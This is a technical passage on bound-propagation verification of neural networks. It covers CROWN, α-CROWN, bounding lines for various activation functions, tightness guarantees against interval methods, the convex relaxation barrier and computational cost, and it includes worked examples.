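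The difficulty is turning the result into a number. After one backward step, the bound is a quadratic function of the activations z in the layer before. Its squared part is zᵀQz, with

Q = WᵀDW,

where W is the weight matrix of the last hidden layer and D is a diagonal matrix. Each diagonal entry of D is an output weight times the η of the parabola that replaced the neuron. If D has both positive and negative entries, the quadratic function generally curves up in some directions and down in others, and finding its true maximum or minimum can be very hard.

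Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using straight lines (η = 0) as upper bounds and parabolas with positive η only as lower bounds. An upper bound on the output uses a neuron's lower bound only where the output weight is negative. All entries of D are then zero or negative, so the function to maximise is concave. For a lower bound on the output, the parabolas appear only with positive weights, so the function to minimise is convex. In both cases, gradient steps that stay within the allowed set find the optimum, usually after a few iterations.

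The variant has seen little use beyond small networks, and Zhang and colleagues report results for it only on two-layer networks. If there is only one hidden layer, z is the input, and the method searches the perturbation set directly. In a deeper network, z is a hidden layer, and the search uses that layer's numerical bounds as its constraints. This discards the links between the hidden neurons and the input, as interval bound propagation does.

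### Tuning the slopes with α-CROWN

The adaptive rule picks one lower line for each unstable neuron, but every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound. *Fast and Complete* introduced *α-CROWN*, which optimizes these slopes to tighten the final bound.

The slope a of the lower line ax can change the output bound substantially. Suppose x ranges over [−1, 3] and the output is ReLU(x) − 0.5x, where the second term comes from a skip connection. The true minimum is 0, at x = 0. If we replace ReLU(x) with ax, the output is at least (a − 0.5)x. The adaptive rule picks a = 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.5, while a = 0 gives −1.5. Choosing a = 0.5 makes the two terms cancel and gives exactly 0, even though it leaves a larger area below ReLU than a = 1 does.

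α-CROWN finds such slopes by gradient steps. Write α for the list of all the free slopes and L(x, α) for the linear lower bound that backward substitution produces with them. The method looks for

max over α of (min over x of L(x, α)), with every slope between 0 and 1.

The dual-norm formula gives the inner minimum. Because the bounds are differentiable, standard machine-learning software can calculate how the final bound changes with each slope. The method then moves every slope slightly in the direction that raises the bound and resets any slope that has left the interval from 0 to 1. In the example above, the bound for a > 0.5 is 0.5 − a, so five steps of 0.1 take the slope from 1 to 0.5 and raise the bound from −0.5 to 0.

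The bound is sound after every step, so the search can stop at any time. Gradient steps do not always find the best slopes, which can leave the bound looser than it could be. Each step also takes time because it needs another bounding pass and a gradient computation. *Fast and Complete* uses 100 steps for the first bound on a problem. When it later splits the problem into smaller cases, it uses up to 10 steps for each case and stops early if the bound becomes positive or no longer improves.

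### How close α-CROWN comes to the best possible lines

A linear program is a natural standard of comparison. For an unstable ReLU neuron, it can use the lower lines 0 and y at once, along with the upper chord. The three lines enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the function's graph on the range. *Fast and Complete* cites an earlier result that, if the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best slopes for α-CROWN give the same final bound as this linear program.

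α-CROWN can do better than the linear program if the intermediate bounds are not fixed. These bounds come from backward substitution too, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers. As the slopes improve, the ranges [l, u] of later neurons can shrink, which brings their bounding lines closer to the function. A linear program cannot adjust the ranges in this way, because making them variables would make the problem non-linear.

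In one example from *Fast and Complete*, the CROWN bound with the usual starting slopes was much looser than the linear program's, but gradient steps on the slopes quickly made it tighter. A new linear program built from the improved intermediate bounds was slightly tighter again, so the advantage came from those bounds and not from how the two methods treat a single neuron. Computing each α-CROWN bound on a graphics processor was also one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving the linear program.

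The remaining looseness comes largely from treating each neuron's range separately. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the pre-activations in a weighted sum of ReLUs can take any combination of values in a box, some choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives the exact minimum of the sum. But the pre-activations that the network can produce usually fill only part of the box. An ℓ2 ball of pre-activations, for example, is much smaller than the box around it.

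Chiu and colleagues therefore look for linear bounds that are valid on a smaller set than the box. Such bounds can lie closer to the function because they need not hold for combinations that never occur. Keeping the chord's slope for the upper line can prevent this improvement. In one of their examples, the line cannot move down at all with that slope, even though the set is smaller. Their method therefore optimises the slopes and offsets together.

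The same tuning works for S-shaped functions, but it adjusts tangent points instead of slopes. On the range [−1, 2], the upper line for tanh may be the tangent at any point from 0.46 to 2. Tangents further to the right are flatter and closer to the curve at the upper end of the range, but further from it at the lower end. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of optimisation as a standard part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on the auto_LiRPA library. The verifier adjusts intermediate and final bounds jointly.

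### GELU, sine, products and softmax

Newer networks use functions that do not fit the three S-shaped cases. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) derives tunable bounding lines for several of these functions and adds them to α,β-CROWN.

**GELU** multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It looks like a smoothed ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. On a range entirely on one side of zero, GELU changes curvature at most once, so Shi and colleagues treat it like an S-shaped function. On a range that crosses zero, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is a tangent. A binary search finds one tangent through the left end of the curve and another through the right end. Any tangent that touches the curve between the points where these two touch it is a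 valid lower line, and Shi and colleagues use gradient steps to choose among them.

**Sine** changes curvature repeatedly. Shi and colleagues first test whether the chord is a valid lower or upper line. If so, they use it without tuning and use a tangent for the other line. If sine only rises or only falls on the range and changes curvature at most once, the S-shaped method applies. Otherwise, the range may contain several peaks and troughs. For the lower line, they shift each end of the range by a multiple of 2π into a standard cycle and search there for a tangent through that end. The tangent point can then move between these two solutions, passing through the bottom of a trough, where the tangent is the horizontal line at −1. The upper line works the same way, with peaks instead of troughs.

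**Products** of two variables x and y already have one lower plane, which uses the lower ends l_x and l_y of their ranges. The upper ends u_x and u_y give a second:

xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y.

A second lower plane for xy, u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y, follows from (u_x − x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0. Li and colleagues call the two lower and two upper planes the McCormick envelopes. When x and y both range over [0, 1], the lower planes are 0 and x + y − 1. The volume between each of these planes and xy is the same, so minimizing it doesn't determine which plane to use. Shi and colleagues use a weighted average of the two, which is sound because both planes are, with a weight α between 0 and 1 that gradient steps can tune.

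**Softmax** turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Transformers use it to decide how much weight each part of the input receives. Li and colleagues list exponentials, sums and divisions as supported operations, so a library can bound softmax by combining the rules for these operations. Wei and colleagues instead derived bounds for softmax as a whole in 2023.

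Shi and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN with Wei's method on three small attention networks, using 500 images of handwritten digits with ε = 0.02. From the smallest network to the largest, α,β-CROWN without branch and bound verified 444, 388 and 176 images, while Wei's method verified 406, 358 and 206. Wei's method, which uses specialised softmax bounds, therefore did better only on the largest network. The two verifiers also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show which softmax bounds are tighter.

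### Functions without a hand-made rule

If nobody has written a rule for a function, auto_LiRPA can often break it into simpler operations and bound each one. The result is sound, but it can be very loose. Paulsen and Wang show this for Swish, which is x times the sigmoid of x, on the range [−1.5, 5.5]. The library first bounds the sigmoid between 0.11x + 0.35 and 0.22x + 0.51. It then applies the rule for products to x and the sigmoid, which gives

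−0.15x − 0.495  ≤  Swish(x)  ≤  0.825x + 0.96.

The upper line is reasonable, but the lower line slopes downward while the function mostly rises. At x = 5.5, the lower line is at −1.32, while Swish is about 5.48. The rule for products treats the two factors as independent, although both depend on the same x. Interval arithmetic has the same problem when it computes x − x.

LinSyn, the tool that Paulsen and Wang built, bounds the function as a whole. It works in three steps:

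1. It samples the function and uses linear programming to find lines that fit closely but may cut through the curve.
2. It estimates how far each line must move to clear the curve, and moves it.
3. It asks dReal, a solver for non-linear inequalities, to prove that the lines are valid, and adjusts them if the proof fails.

The whole process usually takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of lines. In Paulsen and Wang's tests, the final output bounds were often two to five times tighter than those from auto_LiRPA. However, LinSyn proves only that one pair of lines is valid. If α-CROWN changes a slope, the proof no longer applies, and repeating it for every neuron at every gradient step would take far too long.

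Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, solve this problem by choosing the slope first. For any slope m, the smallest offset that puts a line above the function f is

b(m) = max over x in [l, u] of (f(x) − mx).

The line mx + b(m) is then sound for any slope m, so gradient steps can change m freely. Taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives a lower bounding line.

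For many functions, b(m) has an exact formula because the maximum can only occur at l, at u, or where the slope of f equals m. For tanh, the slope equals m at ±artanh(√(1 − m)) when m is between 0 and 1. On the range [−1, 2] with m = 0.5, these points are about ±0.88. Comparing tanh(x) − 0.5x at these points and at the two ends gives the upper line 0.5x + 0.27 and the lower line 0.5x − 0.27. This upper line is tighter at x = 2 than the line through the left end point (1.27 compared with 1.69), but looser at x = −1.

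Other functions, such as Mish, have no such formula. For these, Kern and colleagues enclose the function between two chains of straight segments before the gradient steps begin. Proving the chains valid requires only a limit on how steep the function can be. Calculating b(m) for a new slope then takes a few evaluations at the ends of the segments. The chains loosen the bounds somewhat, but all neurons in a layer share one pair, so the number of computationally intensive proofs depends on the number of segments, not the number of neurons.

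The method also takes less code. Kern and colleagues needed 154 lines for a set of functions that takes 1,340 lines in α-CROWN. For GELU and tanh, their starting lines were better than those from α-CROWN's hand-made rules. Across their experiments, the method verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as existing tools.

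## What can be proved about tightness, with a network worked by hand

CROWN's bounds are usually tighter than interval bounds, but not always. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show both outcomes:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5
z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5
y = σ(z₁) + σ(z₂)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the pre-activations, y is the output, and each input ranges over [−1, 1]. The two inputs can move each pre-activation by at most 2 from its centre of 0.5, so both lie in [−1.5, 2.5]. These ranges are exact and both methods start from them, so any difference in the final bounds comes from how the methods treat the activation function.

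### The network with ReLU

The true minimum of y is 0, because ReLU is never negative and the input x₁ = −1, x₂ = 0 makes both pre-activations −0.5. Raising x₁ never lowers y, so the maximum lies at x₁ = 1. The pre-activations there are 1.5 + x₂ and 1.5 − x₂, which are both positive and add up to 3 for every x₂, so the true range is [0, 3].

The interval method bounds each activation by [0, 2.5] and adds the two ranges to get [0, 5]. An output of 5 would require x₂ to be 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second.

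For CROWN's upper bound, each ReLU gets the chord over [−1.5, 2.5], which is 0.625(z + 1.5). Both output weights are 1, so CROWN uses the upper line for both neurons:

y ≤ 0.625(z₁ + 1.5) + 0.625(z₂ + 1.5)
 = 0.625(z₁ + z₂ + 3)
 = 0.625(2x₁ + 4)
 = 1.25x₁ + 2.5.

The x₂ terms cancel when CROWN substitutes the definitions of z₁ and z₂. At x₁ = 1 the bound is 3.75, compared with the interval method's 5 and the true maximum of 3.

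The lower bound comes out differently. Since 2.5 is larger than 1.5, the adaptive rule gives the lower line slope 1, and

y ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ + 1 ≥ −1.

This is worse than the interval method's 0. With a general slope a, the bound is a(2x₁ + 1), whose minimum is −a. Slope 0 gives the exact answer, Fast-Lin's slope of 0.625 gives −0.625, and the adaptive rule's slope of 1 gives −1, the worst of the available bounds. Slope 1 leaves less area between ReLU and its lower bound than slope 0 does, but most of that reduction is at large positive pre-activations, while the minimum of y occurs where both pre-activations are slightly negative.

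A shortcut makes the role of the lines easier to see. Both neurons use the same line h, and z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ + 1, so

h(z₁) + h(z₂) = 2h(x₁ + 0.5).

The argument x₁ + 0.5 ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. If neither line slopes downward, CROWN's upper bound is therefore twice the height of the upper line at 1.5, and its lower bound is twice the height of the lower line at −0.5.

If we add another ReLU neuron with pre-activation y − 4, the interval method bounds that pre-activation by [−4, 1], so the neuron is unstable and its output could be as large as 1. CROWN bounds it by [−5, −0.25], so the neuron is dead. Its output is exactly 0, and it adds no error to the bounds on later layers. CROWN's lower bound is looser here, but only the upper bound determines whether the neuron is dead. In a deep network, modestly tighter bounds in one layer can show that neurons in the next layer are stable, so those neurons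 add no relaxation error.

### The same network with tanh

With tanh, the maximum again lies at x₁ = 1, where y = tanh(1.5 + x₂) + tanh(1.5 − x₂). Both arguments are positive, and tanh is concave there, so the sum is largest when they are equal, at x₂ = 0. The true maximum is 2 tanh(1.5) = 1.810. The interval method gives an upper bound of 2 tanh(2.5) = 1.973.

CROWN's default upper line on a range that includes zero passes through the left end of the curve, here (−1.5, −0.905), and touches the curve further right. The touching point is at about 0.632, where the slope is about 0.687. At z = 1.5 the line has height

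−0.905 + 0.687 × 3 = 1.156,

and doubling the unrounded value gives an upper bound of 2.311. This is looser than the interval bound. It is even looser than 2, which bounds the sum of any two tanh values without any calculation.

Other tangents give tighter bounds. The tangent at 2.5 has slope 0.0266, so its height at z = 1.5 is 0.9866 − 0.0266 = 0.960, and the bound is 1.920. The tangent at 1.5 touches the curve at z = 1.5, where the bound is evaluated, so the bound is 1.810, the true maximum.

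| Upper line for tanh | Height at z = 1.5 | Height at z = 2.5 | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, as in the interval method | 0.987 | 0.987 | 1.973 |
| CROWN's default tangent, touching at 0.632 | 1.156 | 1.843 | 2.311 |
| Tangent at 2.5 | 0.960 | 0.987 | 1.920 |
| Tangent at 1.5 | 0.905 | 1.086 | 1.810 |

CROWN's default works well for the lower bound. The lower line passes through the right end of the curve and is tangent to it at about −0.880, with slope 0.501. Its value at −0.5 is −0.516, so the lower bound is −1.032. This is much tighter than the interval method's 2 tanh(−1.5) = −1.810, and close to the true minimum of 2 tanh(−0.5) = −0.924. With the same activation function and rules, however, CROWN's upper bound is looser than the interval method's.

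### Intervals as CROWN with constant lines

The comparison becomes simpler if we treat the interval method as one way of choosing CROWN's lines. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, proved that CROWN reduces to interval bound propagation if every neuron gets the horizontal lines

h_L(z) = σ(l) and h_U(z) = σ(u).

These lines are sound for any activation function that never decreases. One step of the backward recursion shows that CROWN with these lines reduces to the interval rule. Each line has slope zero, so replacing the last hidden layer's activations makes every coefficient zero and leaves only a constant. For the upper bound, this constant is the sum of the bias, σ(u) times each positive weight, and σ(l) times each negative weight, as in the interval rule. Exchanging the two lines gives the lower bound.

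In the worked network with ReLU, the constant lines are 0 and 2.5. Twice their heights gives [0, 5], as before.

To find when CROWN is at least as tight as the interval method, we therefore need to know when replacing one set of lines with another improves the bound. Lyu and colleagues call a lower line tighter than another if it is at least as high at every point of [l, u], and an upper line tighter if it is at least as low at every point. Many pairs of lines cannot be compared this way, including the lower lines 0 and z for an unstable ReLU neuron.

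### Why tighter lines give tighter bounds

The earlier paper *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) links the bounding lines to the output bounds by comparing CROWN with a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are linear. The program's variables are the input, the pre-activations and the activations. It keeps the weighted sums exact, restricts each pre-activation to its known range [l, u], and lets each activation take any value between its two bounding lines. The minimum output over all such combinations is a sound lower bound, because they include the values the network actually computes.

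*Fastened CROWN* proves that CROWN's formula gives exactly this minimum if three conditions hold: each activation has one line on each side, both methods use the same lines, and each method keeps the same lines for a neuron whichever later quantity it is bounding. The paper calls the last condition self-consistency. Original CROWN satisfies it because it draws a neuron's lines once and keeps them. So with one line per side, a linear programming solver gives no tighter a bound than backward substitution.

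Monotonicity follows because tighter lines allow each activation fewer values, which shrinks the linear program's feasible set. Its minimum, and therefore CROWN's lower bound, can only rise or stay the same. By the same argument, the upper bound can only fall or stay the same.

*Fastened CROWN* reports cases without the self-consistency condition in which tighter lines gave looser bounds. This can happen because CROWN uses the range [l, u] to draw a neuron's lines but does not enforce it during substitution. Suppose a ReLU neuron's pre-activation z has the known range [−1, 1], but the lines in earlier layers are so loose that substitution only shows z to be at most 3. The chord 0.5(z + 1) is a tighter upper line on [−1, 1] than the constant 1, but substitution evaluates it at z = 3, so it bounds the activation by 2 while the constant line bounds it by 1.

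A weaker condition is enough to rule this out. When CROWN substitutes through the looser of the two sets of lines, the resulting range for every hidden neuron must be at least as tight as the known range. The known ranges can come from any sound method. Constant lines meet this condition with interval ranges because they reproduce those ranges exactly, which allows the comparison with the interval method.

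Dropping self-consistency can tighten the bounds, because the lines for the earlier layers can then be chosen separately for each later neuron. *Fastened CROWN* optimizes these lines with gradient steps. It proves that, with slopes fixed, moving an upper line down or a lower line up never loosens the bound, even without self-consistency. Only the choice of slope involves a trade-off, so the search needs just one free number per line.

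### The theorem and its ordering of methods

Lyu, Guo and colleagues combine these results to guarantee that CROWN with their "tight" rule for ReLU is never looser than the interval method. The rule keeps the chord as the upper line of an unstable neuron and always uses 0 as the lower line. Active and inactive neurons get exact lines, as usual. The guarantee holds because each of these lines is at least as tight as the constant one.

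Their Theorem 2 also ranks three cheaper hybrids. One is CROWN-IBP. Another, linear bound propagation (LBP), works like the forward version of CROWN. The third, CROWN-LBP, is CROWN-IBP with hidden ranges from LBP instead of intervals. If all of them use the tight rule, their lower bounds satisfy

IBP ≤ LBP ≤ CROWN-LBP ≤ CROWN,
IBP ≤ CROWN-IBP ≤ CROWN-LBP ≤ CROWN,

and their upper bounds satisfy the same inequalities in reverse. The theorem does not rank LBP against CROWN-IBP. It also says nothing about the size of the differences, and some can be zero. In the worked network, the only hidden layer has exact ranges from the start, so with the tight rule all four linear methods give [0, 3.75].

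The proof, in *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, compares neighbouring methods in the ordering:

- **IBP and CROWN-IBP** use the same hidden ranges. Only the lines in the final substitution differ, and the tight lines are at least as tight as the constant ones.
- **IBP and LBP** differ in the same way at each layer. A separate argument shows that tighter lines also tighten LBP's bounds, provided the slopes are not negative.
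- **LBP and CROWN-LBP** use the same hidden ranges and lines. CROWN-LBP's backward pass adds up each activation's coefficients before bounding it, which can only tighten the result.
- **CROWN-LBP and CROWN** differ in the hidden ranges. CROWN's ranges are at least as narrow, and narrower ranges lead to tighter lines, layer after layer.

The last step depends on the line rule. Under the tight rule, narrowing the range of an unstable neuron lowers the chord and leaves the lower line at 0, unless the neuron becomes stable and both lines become exact. Under the adaptive rule, narrowing can make the lower line worse at some points. For example, a neuron with range [−3, 2.5] gets slope 0. If a better method narrows the range to [−1.5, 2.5], the slope switches to 1, and the new line lies below the old one for every negative pre-activation. Computing tighter bounds on the hidden layers can therefore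 produce a looser bound on the output.

### Why the default rules fall outside the guarantee

For ReLU, only the lower line can be looser than the corresponding constant bound. The chord never rises above u on the range, so it is always at least as tight as the constant upper line. For an unstable neuron, a lower line at least as tight as the constant 0 must be non-negative on the whole range, and to be sound it must also be no higher than 0 for negative pre-activations. Only slope 0 meets both requirements. The adaptive rule chooses slope 1 whenever u ≥ |l|, so it breaks the condition for every such unstable neuron.

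For tanh and other smooth functions, the condition fixes a point on each line. An upper line must be at least σ(u) at z = u to be sound and at most σ(u) there to be as tight as the constant, so it must pass through the right end of the curve. CROWN's default upper line on a mixed range passes through the left end instead, and it is too high at u unless the rule falls back on the chord. In the worked network, it reaches 1.843 at z = 2.5, where the constant line is at 0.987. The tangent at 2.5 passes through the right end, so its bound of 1.920 was guaranteed to be at least as good as the interval bound.

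The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The tangent at 1.5 violates it, since its height is 1.086 at z = 2.5, but still gives the exact maximum. Similarly, slope 1 would be the better choice for a ReLU neuron if the output reached its minimum where that neuron was strongly active. A rule that only allows lines at least as tight as the constant line everywhere excludes these better choices. Lyu, Guo and colleagues found that the adaptive rule usually gives tighter bounds than the tight rule on ordinarily trained networks. On networks trained to have small interval bounds, the tight rule can give tighter bounds.

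We can keep the adaptive rule and still get the guarantee by computing both the CROWN and interval bounds, then taking the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound. For example, if y ≥ −1 and y ≥ 0 are both sound, we can keep only y ≥ 0 because it implies the other. In the worked network, this gives [0, 3.75] for ReLU and [−1.032, 1.973] for tanh, each tighter than the range from either method alone. The interval pass adds little computation.

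The same comparison can narrow the ranges of hidden neurons before CROWN draws their lines. The comparison must still include the final output, because narrower hidden ranges alone do not guarantee a better result. For example, when CROWN evaluated the chord of one neuron at 3, the substitution went outside that neuron's narrow known range.

Choosing different lines can give a tighter bound than keeping the better of two existing ones. For tanh, the better existing bound is 1.973, but a different tangent gives 1.810. α-CROWN, which adjusts the lines by gradient steps, can find that tangent, and for ReLU it can move the slope from 1 to 0. Because it always allows slope 0 for an unstable ReLU neuron, the best slopes never give a looser bound than the interval method, but the gradient steps may stop before reaching them.

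### The limit of relaxing each neuron separately

Better bounding lines cannot remove all the looseness. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied how tight a bound can be when a method replaces each activation function separately with a convex region containing its graph. Their framework covers CROWN, Fast-Lin, DeepPoly and the interval method, among others.

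For a single neuron, the best region lies between the highest convex function below σ and the lowest concave function above it. For ReLU, this is the triangle formed by the chord and the lines 0 and z. For tanh on a wide mixed range, each boundary is a straight segment joined to a piece of the curve. A method reaches the tightest bound possible in the framework if it uses the best region for every neuron and solves the resulting problem exactly for every hidden range and the output. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

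In the worked network with ReLU, both pre-activations are 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the triangle allows each activation to rise to the chord's height of 1.875. The output is then 3.75, which is the barrier on the upper side. CROWN's upper bound already equals this barrier, and with slope 0 its lower bound also equals the barrier on the lower side. No other choice of lines can prove an upper bound on y below 3.75, although the true maximum is 3. With tanh, the barrier is [−1.032, 1.810], so the best lines give the exact maximum but a lower bound slightly below the true minimum.

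Some methods start from the dual problem. They assign a weight to each constraint violation and search for the weights that give the best bound. Salman and colleagues proved that these methods have the same limit. For ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and several other functions, the best dual bound is the same whether the dual starts from the relaxed problem or from the original one with the exact activation functions. They also showed that a known dual algorithm reproduces CROWN if it uses the adaptive slopes.

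α-CROWN stays within the barrier too. It can beat a linear program whose hidden ranges are fixed and loose, but the barrier assumes the best hidden ranges that such programs can find. Every range that α-CROWN computes comes from lines around single neurons, so none can be tighter than those.

In practice, the gap between CROWN and the barrier depends on the network. *Fastened CROWN* measured ℓ∞ certified radii for ReLU networks on handwritten digits. With 20 neurons per layer, the linear program with the full triangle gave radii about 10% larger than CROWN's for 5 layers and 34% larger for 20 layers. Choosing better single lines by gradient steps achieved most of this gain, with improvements of 7% and 31% respectively. On a 7-layer network with 100 neurons per layer, the linear programs did not finish one image within 10,000 seconds.

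The gap between the barrier and the exact value can be much larger. Salman and colleagues computed the barrier for a range of ReLU networks, using a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, tested on handwritten digits. Attacks give a lower limit on the true worst-case error. The exact solver had up to an hour per problem, and the table shows a range if it ran out of time. The greedy method is the dual algorithm mentioned above, a close relative of CROWN that needs no solver.

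| Training of the network | ε | Error found by attack | Exact solver | Verified error at the barrier | Verified error, greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On bounds from the greedy method | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

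In the first row, the true error is at most 13.48%, but even the best relaxation of single neurons cannot verify 26.41% of the images. At least 12.93 percentage points of that 26.41% are due to the looseness of the relaxation. Moving from the greedy method to the barrier reduces the unverified share by less than 9 points and takes vastly more computing time. Only the network trained on the bounds has a barrier close to its true error.

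Certified radii showed a similar pattern. On handwritten digits, the radii at the barrier were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest successful attack for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples. The attacks may have missed closer adversarial examples, which would explain part of this gap. Salman and colleagues had enough computing time to test only ten images per dataset.

A method can get past the barrier only by using information that single-neuron regions discard. Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness: the regions treat a layer's pre-activations as if they filled a box, errors in early ranges carry over to later ones, and every unstable neuron adds some error. Branch and bound addresses the last source by splitting unstable neurons into an active and an inactive case. In the worked network, splitting one neuron leaves the upper bound at 3.75. Splitting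 both gives four cases. The network is linear in each case, and the largest maximum among them is the exact value of 3.

Another approach is to relax an activation together with the weighted sum that feeds it. The resulting bound can depend on x₁ and x₂ separately instead of only on z₁. In the worked network,

ReLU(z₁) ≤ 0.25x₁ + x₂ + 1.25

holds at all four corners of the input square. It therefore holds everywhere on the square, because ReLU(z₁) is a convex function of the inputs. The mirror-image bound for the other neuron is 0.25x₁ − x₂ + 1.25. Adding the two gives y ≤ 0.5x₁ + 2.5, which is at most 3, so the upper bound is exact without any splitting.

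*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) shows that a tighter relaxation can get past the barrier while still treating each neuron separately. Its fast propagation-based algorithm verified more than the strongest possible method in the framework of Salman and colleagues. The barrier therefore limits methods such as CROWN, which bound each activation as a function of its own pre-activation alone, but not fast bound propagation in general.

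## Counting operations and memory for CROWN, intervals and their hybrids

CROWN needs more computation than interval bound propagation, and the difference grows with the network's depth and width. We can estimate it by counting multiplications.

Take a network with L layers, counting the output layer (the earlier formulas called this number m). It has n inputs, n neurons in each hidden layer and n_L outputs, where n_L is much smaller than n. A forward pass multiplies one list of numbers by a weight matrix in each layer, which takes

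(L − 1)n² + n_L·n

multiplications. The cost is O(Ln²), a notation that ignores constant factors and smaller terms. The interval method multiplies by both W and |W| in each layer, so it takes twice as many.

### Why CROWN takes about Ln times as long as a forward pass

To bound the pre-activations of hidden layer k, CROWN starts with that layer's n-by-n weight matrix and substitutes backward to the input. This takes k − 1 matrix products, and each product of two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. Layer 1 needs no product, layer 2 needs one, and the last hidden layer needs L − 2. The output layer needs L − 1 products, but with only n_L rows. For bounds on one side, upper or lower, the total is

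(L − 1)(L − 2)/2 · n³ + (L − 1)·n_L·n².

The first term dominates in wide networks with at least two hidden layers, so the operation count is O(L²n³), the figure Zhang and colleagues give for CROWN. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) derives the same figure for DeepPoly by writing each substitution step as a matrix product. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) keeps the smaller term and gives O(Ln²(Ln + n_L)).

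The extra factor of about Ln has two causes. CROWN carries back a row of coefficients for each of the n neurons in a layer, while a forward pass carries a single list of numbers. CROWN also takes these rows back to the input for every layer it bounds, while a forward pass crosses each layer once. Xu and colleagues reach the same result by counting rows. Carrying one row back takes about as much computation as one backpropagation, and CROWN needs a row for every hidden neuron and every output.

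Doubling the width multiplies the interval cost by about 4 and CROWN's by about 8. In a deep network, doubling the depth roughly doubles the interval cost and quadruples CROWN's.

### A worked count

Suppose the input and three hidden layers are each 1,024 wide and there are 10 outputs, so L = 4. A forward pass takes 3 × 1,024² + 10 × 1,024 multiplications, or about 3.2 million, and the interval method takes about 6.3 million.

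To compute either the upper or the lower bounds, CROWN uses one full matrix product for the second hidden layer and two for the third, which take 3 × 1,024³, or about 3.2 billion, multiplications. Carrying the 10 output rows back through three layers adds 3 × 10 × 1,024², or about 31 million. Computing both bounds takes about 6.5 billion multiplications, roughly 1,000 times as many as interval propagation. Fast-Lin takes half as many as CROWN because its upper and lower bounds have the same coefficients.

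The final pass from the outputs accounts for only 1% of CROWN's multiplications. Computing the intermediate bounds takes nearly all the rest, so the hybrids that need less computation replace that part of the method.

The count covers one value of ε and one choice of bounding lines. A binary search for the certified radius repeats the calculation in every trial, and α-CROWN repeats it in every gradient step. Luna, the C++ program by LeCates and Wu, reruns the full CROWN analysis at each step and optimises the lower and upper bounds separately. With the 20 steps they used in their tests, it runs about 40 analyses and also computes their gradients.

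### CROWN-IBP

CROWN-IBP computes the ranges of hidden neurons with interval propagation and substitutes backward only once, from the output. This backward pass takes (L − 1)·n_L·n² multiplications for either lower or upper bounds, which is O(Ln²n_L). In the example, lower bounds on the 10 outputs take about 38 million multiplications, including those for the intervals. This is 6 times as many as interval propagation alone takes and less than 1% of what CROWN takes. Lower bounds are enough to certify a prediction if the outputs are margins.

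CROWN-IBP requires more computation relative to intervals as the number of classes grows. With the same hidden layers and 200 classes, as in Tiny ImageNet, it would require about 95 times as much computation as intervals. Xu and colleagues remove this dependence on the number of classes during training with loss fusion, which treats the training loss as the network's only output, so the backward pass carries one row instead of one per class. This reduces the computation to O(Ln²), the same order as for intervals, and in the 10-class example it would be about 1.5 times that of intervals. Loss fusion bounds the loss as a whole, not each margin.

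### Linear bound propagation and Relaxed CROWN

Linear bound propagation (LBP), from Lyu and colleagues, avoids going back to the input for every layer. For each neuron, it stores two linear functions of the input, one below the pre-activation and one above it. It works forward:

1. In layer 1, set both functions equal to the pre-activation, which is already linear in the input.
2. Use the dual norm to turn the two functions into a numerical range for each neuron, and draw the bounding lines from these ranges.
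3. To get the lower function of a neuron in the next layer, look at each neuron that feeds it. If the weight is positive, apply that neuron's lower line to its lower function. If the weight is negative, apply its upper line to its upper function. Multiply the results by the weights, add them up and add the bias.
4. Exchange lower and upper to get the upper function, and repeat from step 2 until the output.

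Step 3 assumes that the lines do not slope downward, which holds for the usual choices.

At each layer, LBP multiplies the weight matrix by a matrix with one column per network input. With n₀ inputs, this takes O(Ln²n₀) operations, which is linear in depth. In the example, LBP takes about 4.3 billion multiplications, two-thirds of CROWN's total. With ten hidden layers of the same width, it would take about one-fifth as many as CROWN. It also takes far fewer than CROWN if the network has few inputs, as many controllers do. Xu and colleagues, whose forward method is similar, point out that only the inputs that vary count towards n₀. They suggest their method for networks with far more outputs than varying inputs, such as some generative models.

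To bound a layer, Relaxed CROWN substitutes backward through at most v layers, then inserts the linear functions of the input already computed for the layer it reaches. Each layer therefore needs at most v matrix products. The method is LBP when v = 1 and CROWN when v is large enough to reach the input every time. For ten hidden layers as wide as the input, computing either the lower or the upper bounds of the hidden layers takes 9 full matrix products with v = 1, 17 with v = 2 and 45 with CROWN.

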